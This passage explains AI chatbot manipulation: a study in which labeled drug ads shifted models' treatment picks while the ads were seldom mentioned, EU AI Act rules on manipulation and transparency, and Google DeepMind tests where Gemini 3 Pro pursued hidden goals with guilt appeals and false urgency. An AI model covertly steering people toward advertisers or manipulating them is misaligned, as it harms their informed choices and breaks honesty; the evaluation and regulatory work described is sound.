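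A chatbot can also favor an advertiser in its advice without being told to. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 medical cases. When researchers put a clearly labeled drug advertisement before the case, the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers, up from 35%. In a subset of written answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. They often switched from one suitable treatment to another, so the answers still looked sensible.

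The tests handle this case less well because they mostly assume that someone is trying to influence the patient. The advertiser was trying to, but the company running the chatbot may not have known that the advertisement would affect the chatbot's answers. Once a company knows this, it can no longer call the effect an accident. The researchers recommend testing models with and without advertisements and keeping promotional material separate from medical advice.

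### What the law forbids

Sunstein notes that the law has long dealt with force and fraud but rarely with manipulation, which comes in many degrees and is hard to regulate without restricting free speech. The European Union's AI Act is an exception. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
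- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to them, to another person or to a group.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A home energy report would not come close to meeting these conditions, even if an AI system wrote it. A chatbot that secretly promoted a slightly worse fund might well meet the first three, but it is unclear whether the harm would be significant.

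The harm from a worse fund starts small and grows. Suppose someone has €10,000 in a fund that earns 5% a year, and a chatbot persuades them to move it to one that earns 4.8% because its fees are higher. After a year, they have €20 less than if they had stayed. After 30 years, they have €40,800 instead of €43,200, a loss of about €2,400. If a million people took the same advice, they would together lose about €20 million in the first year and €2.4 billion over 30 years.

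Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could count the €2,400 and not only the €20. Under the European Commission's guidelines on banned practices, formally adopted in July 2025, whether harm is significant is a matter of judgment. The factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, how many are affected, and whether effects build up. The number of people therefore counts, but there is no formula for adding up small losses. If a million people lost €20 each, a regulator could argue that they had suffered significant harm as a group, and the company could reply that no individual had.

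Other rules fill part of the gap. EU consumer law already bans hidden advertising, whether or not it causes significant harm. Under EU investment law, a firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund to a customer must generally act in that customer's best interests. The firm also may not pay its staff to recommend one product when another would suit the customer better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to apply a similar rule to the instructions firms give AI systems. They also propose that firms should not recommend a product that is worse in every outcome than an equivalent one, unless they document a reason specific to the customer. In the United States, brokers cannot meet their duty to retail customers through disclosure alone.

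The AI Act's transparency rule is weaker. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this will do little to limit a chatbot's influence, since most people already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising are a better model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors, but they do not cover chatbots.

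### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Several AI companies mention manipulation in the documents they publish about their models, and Google DeepMind has described its tests in the most detail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It distinguishes harm in the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from harm in the outcome, which depends on what people then believe or do.

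Nine studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements after talking to Gemini 3 Pro or reading cards that argued for one side. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive people.

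An AI system then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Both versions were better than the cards at changing people's views on policy. But they were about as effective as each other, so the additional manipulative responses seem to have added little.

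The results differed by subject. With investments, instructions to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views. With supplements, the model without those instructions strengthened views less often than the cards did. Results also differed between India and the other two countries, the UK and the US, in most comparisons. A company therefore cannot assume that a model harmless in one setting will be harmless in another.

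Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds or acted, but fair arguments can have the same effects as manipulative ones. The supplements and funds in the study were fictional because causing real harm would have been unethical. The researchers deliberately counted effects that fall short of the AI Act's standard of significant harm, partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society.

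The company's safety policy has a much higher threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The category covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A chatbot that quietly moved a million savers into a slightly worse fund would probably not reach that threshold, even though those savers could lose billions of euros over 30 years.
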